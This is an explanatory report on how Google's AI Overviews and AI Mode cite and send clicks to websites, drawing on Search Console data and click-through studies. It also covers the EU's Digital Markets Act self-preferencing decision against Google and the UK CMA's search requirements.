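Xu and colleagues got a different result for google.com. They ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 61,212 citations from 7,583 AI Overviews. YouTube came first with 5.49% of citations, followed by Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and USA Today. Google.com wasn't in the top five, so its share was at most 2.8%.

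The searches probably explain much of this. More than half were about sports, while travel made up 0.5% and shopping 0.3%, so few needed business cards or product panels. The researchers also collected the references attached to each overview, which may not include the underlined words that open another Google search. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Grossman and colleagues' finding or SE Ranking's earlier count of overviews that linked to Google's results.

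Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains in an AI Overview were missing from the first page of results for the same search. The proportion depends on how much of the page a researcher counts, and it rises to 52% for the first ten links alone. Xu and colleagues counted about 32 links per page, while Grossman and colleagues counted about nine.

The same choice affects Xu and colleagues' finding on quality. Sources in AI Overviews had an average credibility score of 0.732 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for the full first page of ordinary results. But half of the links on that page went to social media and other sites with user-generated content. When the researchers compared AI Overviews with only the first three ordinary results, the ordinary results scored slightly higher.

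## What happens to clicks

Commercial trackers and academic audits count links that appear on a screen but do not record whether anyone clicks them. Even a perfect measurement of google.com's citation share would therefore not show whether other websites lost visitors.

### One citation share, several outcomes

A card for a plumber might replace a link to the plumber's website, appear next to it, or appear in an answer that previously had no link for that plumber. In the last case, the card could bring the website extra visitors, since the profile behind it can link to the site. All three changes raise google.com's share.

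The table starts with 1,000 imaginary answers that have 20 links each, 18 to outside sites and two to Google. People click 0.5% of the outside links, which gives those sites 90 visits. Google.com's share of the links then rises from 10% to 25% in four ways.

| What changes | Outside links | Google links | google.com's share | Visits to outside sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 90 |
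| Each answer gains four cards, and people click outside links as before | 18,000 | 6,000 | 25% | 90 |
| Each answer gains four cards, and 30 people stop at a card instead of clicking an outside link | 18,000 | 6,000 | 25% | 60 |
| Three cards replace three outside links in each answer, and nobody goes on from a card to a website | 15,000 | 5,000 | 25% | 75 |
| Three cards replace three outside links in each answer, and 15 people go on from a card to a website | 15,000 | 5,000 | 25% | 90 |

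Outside sites lose either no visits or up to a third of them, depending on the row. Distinguishing all the rows would require data on what people click, even if Profound published the number of outside links per answer.

### What Search Console counts

Google gave site owners some of that data on 1 December 2026, when it added clicks and click-through rates to Search Console's report on generative AI features. The report had been available since June, but Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) described it as covering only impressions. According to the definitions quoted in Schwartz's *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (2026), an impression means a user saw a link to the site in an AI feature, and a click means a user went to the site from that feature.

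The number of impressions depends on whether Google groups links by site or by page. According to Google's help page *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, two links to one site in the same answer count as one impression in the report's chart, but the table of pages counts each page separately. If an answer links to a dentist's homepage and price list, and the user clicks one of them, the chart shows one click and one impression, while the table shows one click and two impressions across the two pages.

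Some links that a tracker counts may also produce no impression. TechWyse's *Google's John Mueller Clarifies How Impressions Are Counted* quotes Mueller, who advises site owners for Google, as saying that a link the user has to "activate" counts only after the user activates it. So a source behind a "Show all" button would produce an impression only after someone pressed the button, though a tracker's software might record it either way.

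The report combines AI Mode with AI Overviews, which is its biggest gap for anyone interested in AI Mode. Practical Ecommerce's *Search Console's New AI Data Is a Start* noted in mid-2026 that no filter separated the two, and the first analyses of the December data still give one rate for both. AI Overviews appear on far more searches, so they probably supply most of the clicks.

For privacy reasons, Google also groups queries into topics instead of showing them individually. Sites with too little data don't get the report. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) adds that other software can't yet collect the figures automatically, so site owners have to export them by hand. Each owner sees only their own site's data, so nobody outside Google can use the report to compare google.com's clicks with those of other sites.

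### Whether a visit through a card counts

Clicking a Business Profile card almost certainly doesn't count as a click for the business's website. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* reported in June 2025 that a click in AI Mode counts when the link opens an external page, but the card opens a Google panel. If the card's only link goes to google.com, as in cloro's samples, the website doesn't get an impression either.

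It's less clear what happens when the user then presses the website button in the panel. Google's general rules, in *What are impressions, position, and clicks?*, count links inside a knowledge panel as impressions. Together with Mueller's rule, this suggests that the button would get an impression when the panel opens and a click when the user presses it.

The help page for the AI report has no specific rule for Business Profile cards or product panels, so it is unclear whether the report includes visits that come through them. Google might treat an open panel as part of the AI answer or as a separate part of Search. If it is treated as separate, the visit could appear in the site's overall search total but not in the AI report.

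A business could test this by pointing its profile's website link to a page it uses nowhere else. If the AI report later showed clicks to that page, Google would be counting at least some visits through its panels. The business would need enough traffic to get the report, and many single-location dentists don't have that much.

The same uncertainty applies to a shop's link inside a product panel. When a shopper uses "Buy now", the shop makes a sale but gets no website visit. Phone calls and requests for directions don't open the website either.

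The click-through rate can be a poor warning sign when cards replace links to a website. Imagine that a plumber's website gets 10,000 AI impressions and 200 clicks, a rate of 2%. Cards then replace half of the links to the site, leaving 5,000 impressions and 100 clicks. The rate is still 2%, but the plumber has lost half of the direct visits. Owners can detect this loss by tracking the number of clicks as well.

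### Google's figures and the ten-site check

When Google released the data, it said that its AI features send billions of clicks to the web every week. In the announcement, *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026), which Schwartz quotes, Google also said that half of the sites that get daily impressions in AI features have a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall.

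On the same day, Southern (2026) reported on a check of ten sites for Search Engine Journal in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*. The combined click-through rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate from web search.

The two findings are compatible. If half of sites do better in AI features, the other half do the same or worse, and a group of ten can easily contain more sites from one half than the other. Google's figure also gives every site equal weight. If Southern added up all ten sites' clicks and impressions, the largest sites would have mostly determined the result.

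For example, ten sites might each have a 1% click-through rate from Search overall. In AI features, the five small sites might get 10,000 impressions each and a 2% click-through rate, while the five large ones get 1 million each and a 0.4% rate. Half of the sites would do better in AI features, as in Google's statement, but the combined rate there would be about 0.42%, less than half the overall Search rate.

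*Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) covers about ten sites that together had 165 million AI impressions and roughly 250,000 clicks. The combined click-through rate was 0.15%, but individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. One site had 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, which works out to a rate of about 0.11% for that site and 0.66% for the others combined.

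Click-through rates also depend on the type of page. In *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, Southern (2026) reported on 7 December that the AI rate was lower than the regular rate across whole sites, but when the same pages were compared, it was higher for every page type except homepages. An invented site shows how both can be true.

| Page type | Regular results | AI features |
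|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 400 clicks from 1,000 impressions (40%) | 10 clicks from 100 impressions (10%) |
| Articles | 90 clicks from 9,000 impressions (1%) | 198 clicks from 9,900 impressions (2%) |
| Whole site | 490 clicks from 10,000 impressions (4.9%) | 208 clicks from 10,000 impressions (2.1%) |

The articles do twice as well in AI features as in ordinary results, but the site as a whole does less than half as well, because the homepage brings in most of the ordinary clicks. Many people who see a homepage in ordinary results have probably typed the company's name and already want to go there. AI answers may show homepages to such people less often.

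Other early checks also give mixed results. Google's comparison wasn't true of most of the websites Wilson-Beales examined, but many of these were publishers, and Wilson-Beales cautions that the sites aren't a fair sample of the web. In Schwartz's polls of search marketers, somewhat more respondents reported a lower rate in AI features than a higher one. The respondents chose to take part, but the fairly even split is at least consistent with Google's statement.

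Local businesses are the most relevant group because Business Profile cards are so common in their searches. *Search Console AI Clicks* (Sanchez, 2026) compared five service businesses that were clients of a marketing agency, using data from 5 September to 4 December.

| Business | AI features | Search overall |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle title and registration service | 2.8% | 1.45% |
| Bin-cleaning company | 2.4% | 1.52% |
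| Bail bonds company | 1.8% | 1.05% |
| Commercial cleaning company | 1.6% | 0.41% |
| Portable storage company | 1.2% | 0.25% |

All five had a higher rate in AI features than in search overall, and about half of the title service's clicks from Google came through AI features. The figures for search overall include the AI clicks, so the gap between AI features and ordinary links was probably wider than the table shows.

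These figures don't show that the cards are harmless. Many of the clicks in Sanchez's data may have come from AI Overviews, which linked to local businesses' own sites far more often than AI Mode did in Fisher's test. The agency also included only clients with enough AI traffic to compare, which would leave out a business whose direct links had mostly disappeared.

### What the billions leave open

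Google's claim about the number of clicks is harder to assess than its claim about rates. Southern (2026), in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, reported in July that Google executive Nick Fox had already said that AI features send billions of clicks a week. Google has also said for some time that Search as a whole sends billions of clicks a day. Southern pointed out that outsiders can't check either number.

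The two statements are too imprecise to show what share of Google's outgoing clicks comes from AI features. If they mean two billion clicks a week from AI features and two billion a day in total, the share is about 14%. If the daily total is ten billion, the share is about 3%. Neither statement gives separate figures for AI Mode and AI Overviews.

A large number of clicks could also be smaller than it would have been without the AI answers. Google's other statistic from December, that nearly a third of clicks from AI features go to sites the user hadn't visited from Search in the past year, is also hard to interpret without the same figure for ordinary results, which Google's statement didn't include.

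In August 2025, Reid wrote in a post that the total number of organic clicks, meaning clicks on links that aren't ads, was relatively stable compared with a year earlier. Reid added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where the person doesn't quickly go back to Search. The post doesn't give the underlying figures, and it predates most of AI Mode's growth.

A later experiment on AI Overviews casts some doubt on the idea that the remaining clicks are better. Southern (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* that researchers couldn't detect any change in how visitors behaved when their search had shown a summary. Visitors stayed about as long, and were about as likely to leave straight away or go back to searching. This makes it harder to dismiss lost clicks as visits that websites wouldn't have valued, though it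 doesn't directly refute Reid, who compared all of Search between two years.

A site's click-through rate can fall without the site losing clicks. Seer Interactive (2026) found a case in AI Overviews where impressions more than doubled while clicks stayed flat, which would cut the rate by more than half. Wilson-Beales saw AI impressions rise on every site between two periods while the rate fell on most of them.

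### How often people leave AI Mode

The most direct evidence from 2026 on AI Mode itself is the study of more than 1,000 users that Montti reported in September. It also found that Google sent fewer clicks. The finding covers AI Mode as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from cards and how much from answers that already contain what people wanted.

Solis (2026), in *AI Traffic vs AI Citations*, used estimates from Semrush, which sells marketing data, to analyse US visits in April 2026 to 40 leading sites, ten each in travel, finance, property and shopping. Organic search brought 20.45% of their visits, and AI services together brought 0.19%. AI Mode was a small part of that 0.19%. Its share works out to about one visit in 7,000 to the shopping sites and one in 17,000 to the finance sites.

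Those numbers are small partly because AI Mode handles a small share of searches, so they don't show how often its users click. They also cover big brands, which people can reach without searching. Solis recommends treating them as a rough guide. The April data predate most of the rise in cards that Profound reported.

Solis's comparison of cited and visited pages is more useful for interpreting Profound's finding. Homepages and similar entry pages received 57.7% of the AI traffic to the sites' top pages, but 3.0% of the citations. Pages that help people explore or compare options received 8.9% of the traffic and 57.0% of the citations. The figures cover several AI services, and Solis suspects that some visits came from AI agents following links to complete tasks. Still, they show that a site's citation count can be a very poor estimate of its visits.

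The better-known figures come from 2025 and describe an earlier version of AI Mode. Search Engine Journal's *The Impact Of AI Mode On SEO* cites Semrush's analysis of about 69 million US Google sessions, in which 92% to 94% of AI Mode sessions had no outside click. *Signals in the Clickstream* (Sussman, 2025) used Similarweb data on more than 100,000 AI Mode users from 20 May to 19 August 2025 and found that fewer than about 3% of searches led to a click on a non-Google site.

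These two results are more consistent than they first appear. Semrush's AI Mode sessions averaged two or three queries. If each query had a 3% chance of an outside click, about 6% to 9% of sessions would have at least one such click, close to the 6% to 8% that Semrush found.

In a separate test with set tasks, users visited no outside site in 77.6% of sessions, but shopping tasks led to clicks nearly every time. The mix of questions therefore affects clicks as much as citations. The shopping result may also have changed since Google introduced checkout in AI Mode. The 2025 figures are not a reliable guide to current behaviour, because many more people now use AI Mode and Google has often changed its links.

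### The missing evidence on cards

No published study appears to track where people go next from AI Mode's cards. The closest evidence on product panels comes from ordinary search results, where product widgets that open a Google Shopping panel became more common from November 2024. Search Engine Journal reported that these widgets may reduce clicks to ordinary listings, but this is not a measured effect.

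Experiments by individual sites can't show how many clicks a site would get if Google's AI answers, or the cards inside them, didn't exist. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of the AI features to estimate how much traffic they supplied. Clicks on its regular listings may have increased as a result, so its net loss may have been less than 21%. When one site opts out, Google still shows AI answers with links to other sites, so the test measures only what a site gets from being included.

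Research on AI Overviews offers a better model. Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* compares 150,000 keywords that had an AI Overview with 150,000 informational keywords that didn't. It uses each group's average desktop click-through rate in December 2023, before AI Overviews, and in December 2025. The change in the group without overviews suggests how much click-through rates might have changed anyway. The groups may differ in other ways, but this comparison is much stronger evidence than a single rate.

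A similar study of cards would compare local or product questions that gained cards in spring 2026 with comparable questions that didn't. Outsiders can't do this with Search Console, because it hides individual queries and combines AI Mode with AI Overviews.

Google could get a clearer answer by randomly showing some users cards and others direct links for the same questions. The test would need to measure more than website visits. A restaurant that loses ten visits to its homepage but gains ten bookings through its profile may be better off, while a recipe site that earns money from ads on its pages earns nothing from a reader who stays on Google.

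## Whether Google is unlawfully favouring its own services

A restaurant that takes bookings through its Google profile may be happy with the card, but a restaurant guide that competes with Google and never appears in the answer won't be. The guide's complaint is self-preferencing, which means a platform treats its own services more favourably than its rivals'. The European Union bans this in search rankings under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law for the largest online platforms. On 23 July 2026, about a week after the marketing press reported Profound's finding, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking the ban.

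The Commission's case was about ordinary Google Search. But it covered local and product listings, so its reasoning is the best available guide to how the EU might treat the two cards in AI Mode.

### Two views of the same card

Critics object that Google writes the answer and also owns the directory that the answer links to. Someone who asks for a dentist sees Google's photos, ratings and opening hours in the answer, while a competing directory gets at most a plain link at the side, even if its reviews are better.

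Near Media, a company that analyses local search, has made this argument about ordinary results. In its compliance reports, Google has described the panels as "previews" of search results. Near Media's *Why Google’s typical local search results do not comply with DMA* replies that Google has long marketed Business Profiles as a product, with its own homepage. It adds that, whatever Google calls the panels, they favour Google's reviews and photos.

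Other industries have also complained. *Two Years of Non-Compliance with the DMA*, hosted by the German newspaper publishers' association BDZV, is a joint appeal from a coalition of travel companies, news and magazine publishers, music streaming services and consumer groups. The coalition stresses that Google has over 90% of the EU search market, so a business that dislikes how Google displays it has few other ways to reach people who search.

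The opposing view is that a card is part of the answer. A person who asks which dentists open on Saturday wants names and hours. If AI Mode gave them in a sentence, few people would call that a separate service, and putting them in a box with a photo doesn't obviously change that. The dentists may have supplied the hours, and the profile can link to their own sites. A directory would add another intermediary between patient and dentist, and some directories charge for the introduction.

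The point about who supplied the information is weaker than it looks, because hotels write much of what appears about them on Booking.com, and Booking.com is still a service that competes with others. The point about intermediaries is better, because rival directories and local businesses can want different things. For example, a rule that helps a directory may reduce a dentist's direct visits.

### The three questions in Article 6(5)

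The ban applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission has designated because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. It designated Google's parent, Alphabet, in September 2023, and the ban has applied to Google Search since 7 March 2024.

Near Media's *Google Attempts to Redefine Its Local Services to Avoid DMA Compliance Consequences* quotes Article 6(5) of the DMA. The rule forbids a gatekeeper from favouring its own services over similar ones from other companies when ranking results, or when crawling and indexing pages for that ranking. The gatekeeper must also rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions.

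According to PPC Land, which reviewed the full 153-page decision, the Commission split this issue into three questions. Google is in breach only if the answer to all three is yes.

1. Does Google offer a service that is distinct from its search engine, or additional to it, and show that service in or beside the results?
2. Do other companies offer similar services that Google Search also ranks?
3. Does Google treat its own service more favourably?

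Most of the argument was about the first question. EU law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The Commission found two ways in which a unit on the results page can fall outside this definition. One depends on what people can do with the unit. A list of links to hotels is a search result, but Google's hotel unit had a map with pins, a calendar, a guest selector and up to four offers, some with prices. People could compare competing offers there and start a booking. The other depends on where the unit's contents come from. Google filled its sports results mostly with data licensed from a particular group of companies, so the Commission held that those results didn't come from searching the web at large.

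Google's main defence was that the law already allows this. The DMA defines search results as information in any format, including direct answers. Google argued that a service must search all websites to count as a search engine, but that this requirement doesn't limit what it may show. It also pointed out that crawling misses some information and picks up changes late, so it uses feeds and licensed data as well.

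The Commission agreed that a search result can take any format, but not that every unit is therefore a search result. Google also wanted evidence of what users think they are doing when they use a unit, but the Commission looked only at the unit's functions and the tasks it performs. Google has a reasonable point, because the definition of a search engine doesn't specify how much filtering and comparing turns a result into a separate service. The Commission had to set that threshold itself, and a court could change it.

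On the second question, Google argued that a service is similar only if people would use it as an alternative. The Commission applied a less demanding test, asking whether the two services perform similar tasks. It therefore didn't need to define a market the way it would when reviewing a merger.

For the third question, the Commission looked at prominence as a whole, including how often a service appears, how much information Google shows about it, whether it gets pictures, and what people can do with it on the page. Google can't satisfy the rule by letting rivals into its own unit as partners. The Commission doesn't regard treatment as equal if a rival must, without a good reason, supply Google's service to get equal prominence.

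The Commission didn't have to show that anyone lost money or visitors. In its decision, it said it has no duty to investigate harm when judging how serious a breach is. The law also requires the gatekeeper to show that its compliance measures work.

### What the Commission decided

In its decision *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission found that Google favoured its services for comparing products, flights, trains and lodging, its service for local places, and Google Maps. The finding also covers translation, sports results and games, including a solitaire game that Google's programmers wrote and people can play on the results page. PPC Land counts nine services in all.

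The conduct is easiest to see in the products unit. A comparison site could get an enhanced box in Google's results, but Google's own unit came with a preview page showing prices, ratings, availability, shipping costs and return policies. Users could also go from the unit to more sellers' offers, and it had a Products tab at the top of the page, while no individual comparison site had its own tab.

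For local businesses, Google had removed some links to its own services but kept the address and directions buttons on its preview pages, along with "Reserve a table" for some restaurants. PPC Land reports that these buttons opened Google Maps, while competing services had no comparable link to their own maps.

The European Commission's press release *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) divides the total into €460 million for Search and €430 million for a separate case about Google Play, the Android app store. The Search fine is about 0.13% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, and the legal maximum was 10%. The Commission set the amount partly in light of how new the law was, since this was one of the first decisions under it.

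The decision's orders may matter more than the fine. Google had 60 days from notification to end the breach and explain how it would comply, and it must not repeat the conduct. It could either give similar services the same prominence as its own or remove the extra prominence from its own. The decision doesn't give the notification date, but 60 days from adoption ended on 21 September. If Google doesn't comply, the Commission can adopt a further decision imposing daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue, or about €49 million a day on 2025 figures.

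Google had also begun testing new layouts before the decision. The Commission called the changes to free shopping, hotel and flight results "substantial progress" towards compliance, but its finding concerned the measures then in force.

### AI Mode and local cards

PPC Land reports that AI Overviews and AI Mode are absent from the decision. The Commission said in its press release that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both features, and that talks would continue. The Commission evidently expects the principles to have some bearing on AI answers, but that isn't a finding against either feature, and Google's proposals aren't an admission.

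How the three questions apply depends first on whether an AI answer is part of Google Search or a separate service. If AI Mode is part of Google Search, the questions can apply to a card inside it much as they apply to a unit on a results page. If the written answer is a separate service, the dispute becomes much larger, because Google's rivals would then include other companies that answer questions with AI. A Frankfurt court touched on this issue in a surgeon's case about an AI Overview. According to PPC Land, the court interpreted the idea of a separate product narrowly but recognised that it is unresolved whether such summaries fall within the definition of a search engine.

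If AI Mode is part of Search, and someone in Vienna asks it for a plumber and gets five Business Profile cards, the first question is whether those cards are a distinct service. This is a close question. Each card describes a single firm, and a user who only looks up a phone number isn't comparing offers. But five cards with ratings, prices and hours let the user compare firms, and the Commission has already treated Google's local places service as distinct in ordinary Search. A court might want more, such as a map or filters, before it treated the cards the same way.

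The source of the information in a Business Profile doesn't settle the matter. Only part of it comes from licensed data, whereas the sports results come mostly from such data. Almost any local business can have a free profile, so businesses with profiles are a less selective group than Google's advertising partners. But Google doesn't build the profiles just by searching websites.

Similar services clearly exist, including directories and review sites with their own pages about plumbers. A plumber's own website probably isn't one of them, because it describes a single firm and doesn't help people find or compare others. The legal question therefore differs from the one that worries most of Profound's customers. If a Google card replaces a link to a plumber's site, the plumber might lose visits, but the test compares Google's card with a directory's listing.

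On the third question, the critics have a good case. The card appears inside the answer with a photo and a rating, whereas links to other domains were mostly at the side when Khromova counted them in 2025. If a directory with equally useful listings can't get similar treatment, Google would have to justify the difference. Google would also have to justify any buttons in the card's panel that lead to Google Maps.

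### Product panels

A product panel fits the Commission's reasoning more closely. When it lists several sellers' offers for one phone case, it works much like the preview page in the decision. Some US panels also have a "Buy now" button, which brings them even closer to the Commission's description of a unit where people compare offers and begin a transaction. A panel with a single seller and no checkout is a weaker example because there is little to compare.

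Price-comparison sites provide the similar service. Google could reply that they can take part in the panel, but the decision weakens that reply. On Google's product preview pages in Europe, only comparison sites that send Google data feeds can fill the blocks of offers. If AI Mode uses the same arrangement, a comparison site would supply Google's panel instead of appearing as its competitor.

What equal treatment requires inside a written answer remains unsettled. On a results page, Google can put a rival's box above or beside its own. An answer that names four phone cases has less room, and it's unclear whether Google would have to attach a comparison site's panel to each product, alternate between sites, or use ordinary links for everyone. Removing the panels would be the simplest way to treat everyone equally, but shoppers would lose a convenient list of prices.

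### Why citation share can't prove a breach

How often a service appears is part of its prominence, so a citation count would be relevant evidence. But it isn't enough to answer all three questions, and a single figure for google.com combines links that the law may treat differently. In SE Ranking's February data, more than half of the google.com links opened Google results pages, which may just be the search engine itself.

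A version of AI Mode with fewer links to Google can look more like self-preferencing than one with more. In one hypothetical version, 300 of the 1,000 links in local answers (30%) go to Google's cards, but rival directories can get the same kind of card on the same terms. In a second, only 50 of the 1,000 links (5%) go to Google, but only Google's links have photos and ratings and appear inside the answer.

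The DMA protects people and businesses in the EU, but Fisher's local test covered only US cities, and Profound didn't disclose which countries its prompts covered. Google may show different cards in Europe. A useful test would run the same local and product questions in AI Mode from several EU countries and record where rival services appear, what their links look like, and whether they can get a card without supplying data to Google.

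Click data wouldn't settle whether Google is breaking the rule either. The Commission doesn't have to show harm, so Google could be in breach even if rivals lost no visitors. Nor would a large loss of visitors prove a breach, since it could happen, for instance, if AI Mode gave every service an equally plain link and most people stopped after reading the answer.

### What has changed since July

Google introduced a new layout for search results in Europe on 8 September. The layout changed the units for comparison services and added units for direct suppliers in searches for hotels, flights, transport and products, according to *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* (Southern, 2026). *Google Self-Preferencing* (Januschewsky, 2026) describes one specialised search service at the top, two more below it with less detail, and then a carousel of businesses such as hotels, airlines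 or restaurants. Google removed live prices from the carousel. Rivals such as Expedia and Booking.com can now appear before Google's own results, according to *Google Search is being forced to change* (Mehta, 2026).

*Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an official who told Reuters that the drop in quality from the DMA changes was the largest in Google's 29-year search history. Google executive Nick Fox said the changes would strengthen intermediaries at the expense of local businesses. The company also said earlier DMA changes had reduced free direct-booking traffic to European businesses by 30%.

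That would be a serious loss if the number is right, and it supports the argument that directories and local businesses have different interests. But Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that every figure behind the warning comes from Google. Januschewsky adds that the company hasn't published its method or the period it compared.

Rivals thought Google had changed too little. On 26 September, five days after the deadline if counted from adoption, the Initiative for Neutral Search recorded search results and compared them with examples from the decision. According to Januschewsky, Google still showed its paid shopping box, and competing comparison sites couldn't get an equivalent format. A search for things to do in Brussels still showed Google's own carousel of travel ads first. Sports results and translations also kept their prominent boxes.

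The Initiative represents more than 150 companies and organisations, including competitors of Google, and checked only a handful of units. Its screenshots are still useful because anyone in the EU could repeat the searches. By 30 September, Januschewsky had found no public response from the Commission to the deadline passing. On the day of the decision, rail, airline and hospitality groups had already written in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that the unresolved issue was how compliance would work in practice.

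Google said in July that it was considering an appeal. It had already objected, in a submission to the Commission's 2025 review of the DMA, that companies under investigation can't see the whole case file, although their lawyers can consult it in a data room under restrictions (Google, 2025). The Commission rejected Google's procedural objections in the search decision.

No appeal in the self-preferencing case appears to have become public. Companies normally have two months and ten days from notification to file one, so the deadline probably passed in early October. An appeal wouldn't by itself have suspended the order to comply. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) covers a separate appeal, against an order to share search data with competitors. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* explains that this separate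 appeal also concerns opening Android to rival AI services.

Competitors may also use the decision in national courts. Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026) reported on their preparations within a week. In a recent precedent, a Stockholm court awarded damages on 18 July to the payments company Klarna over Google's treatment of comparison shopping. Courts in damages cases must consider what a claimant lost, so evidence about clicks would matter much more there than it did to the Commission.

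### The publishers' complaint

News publishers have a separate objection to the text of AI answers. In February 2026, the European Publishers Council, which represents large media groups, complained to the Commission that Google was abusing its dominance through AI Overviews and AI Mode. It said Google uses publishers' work without paying fairly or giving them an effective way to refuse. The Commission had already opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of content for AI.

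This complaint relies on general competition law, not Article 6(5). A newspaper that paid a reporter to investigate care homes may object when AI Mode summarises the findings, even if the answer contains no Google card and links prominently to the newspaper. The publishers' case could therefore be decided either way without settling whether Business Profile cards break the DMA. The two disputes overlap when a publisher also runs a service that competes with Google's local listings, such as a restaurant guide.

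### The rules in the UK

The UK is no longer in the EU and has its own regime, run by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA writes specific requirements for Google rather than applying one general ban.

| Requirement | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers | Imposed in early June 2026 | Lets publishers opt out of AI features and requires clearer attribution |
| Fair ranking | Announced on 17 June 2026 | Requires objective, non-discriminatory ranking and more information for businesses |
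| Data portability | Announced on 17 June 2026 | Lets users transfer their search data to authorised companies |
| User choice | Still pending on 5 November 2026 | Would make it easier to choose another search service |

Southern's *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK* (2026) covers the first requirement, and Telecompaper's *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search* covers the next two. The CMA published responses to its consultation on the last requirement, user choice, on 26 October (*Google's general search services*, 2026). Ten days later, Wraight's *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (2026) reported that the CMA hadn't finished analysing them.

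The fair ranking requirement matters most for the cards. Deccan Chronicle's *UK Introduces New Rules to Ensure Fairness in Google Search* (2026) quotes its standard as "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". Southern's *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes* (2026) reported that the requirement applies to organic results, including AI Overviews. The CMA's underlying designation of Google's search business also covers AI Mode.

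A British directory could use the requirement to ask why Google's listings get cards and its own don't. It would first have to establish that a card is an organic result and that choosing a card over a link is a matter of ranking. Those points are as unsettled as the equivalent question in Brussels. The duty to give notice could have a more immediate effect. If it covers new types of card, Google would have to tell British businesses before making a change like the one Profound reported.
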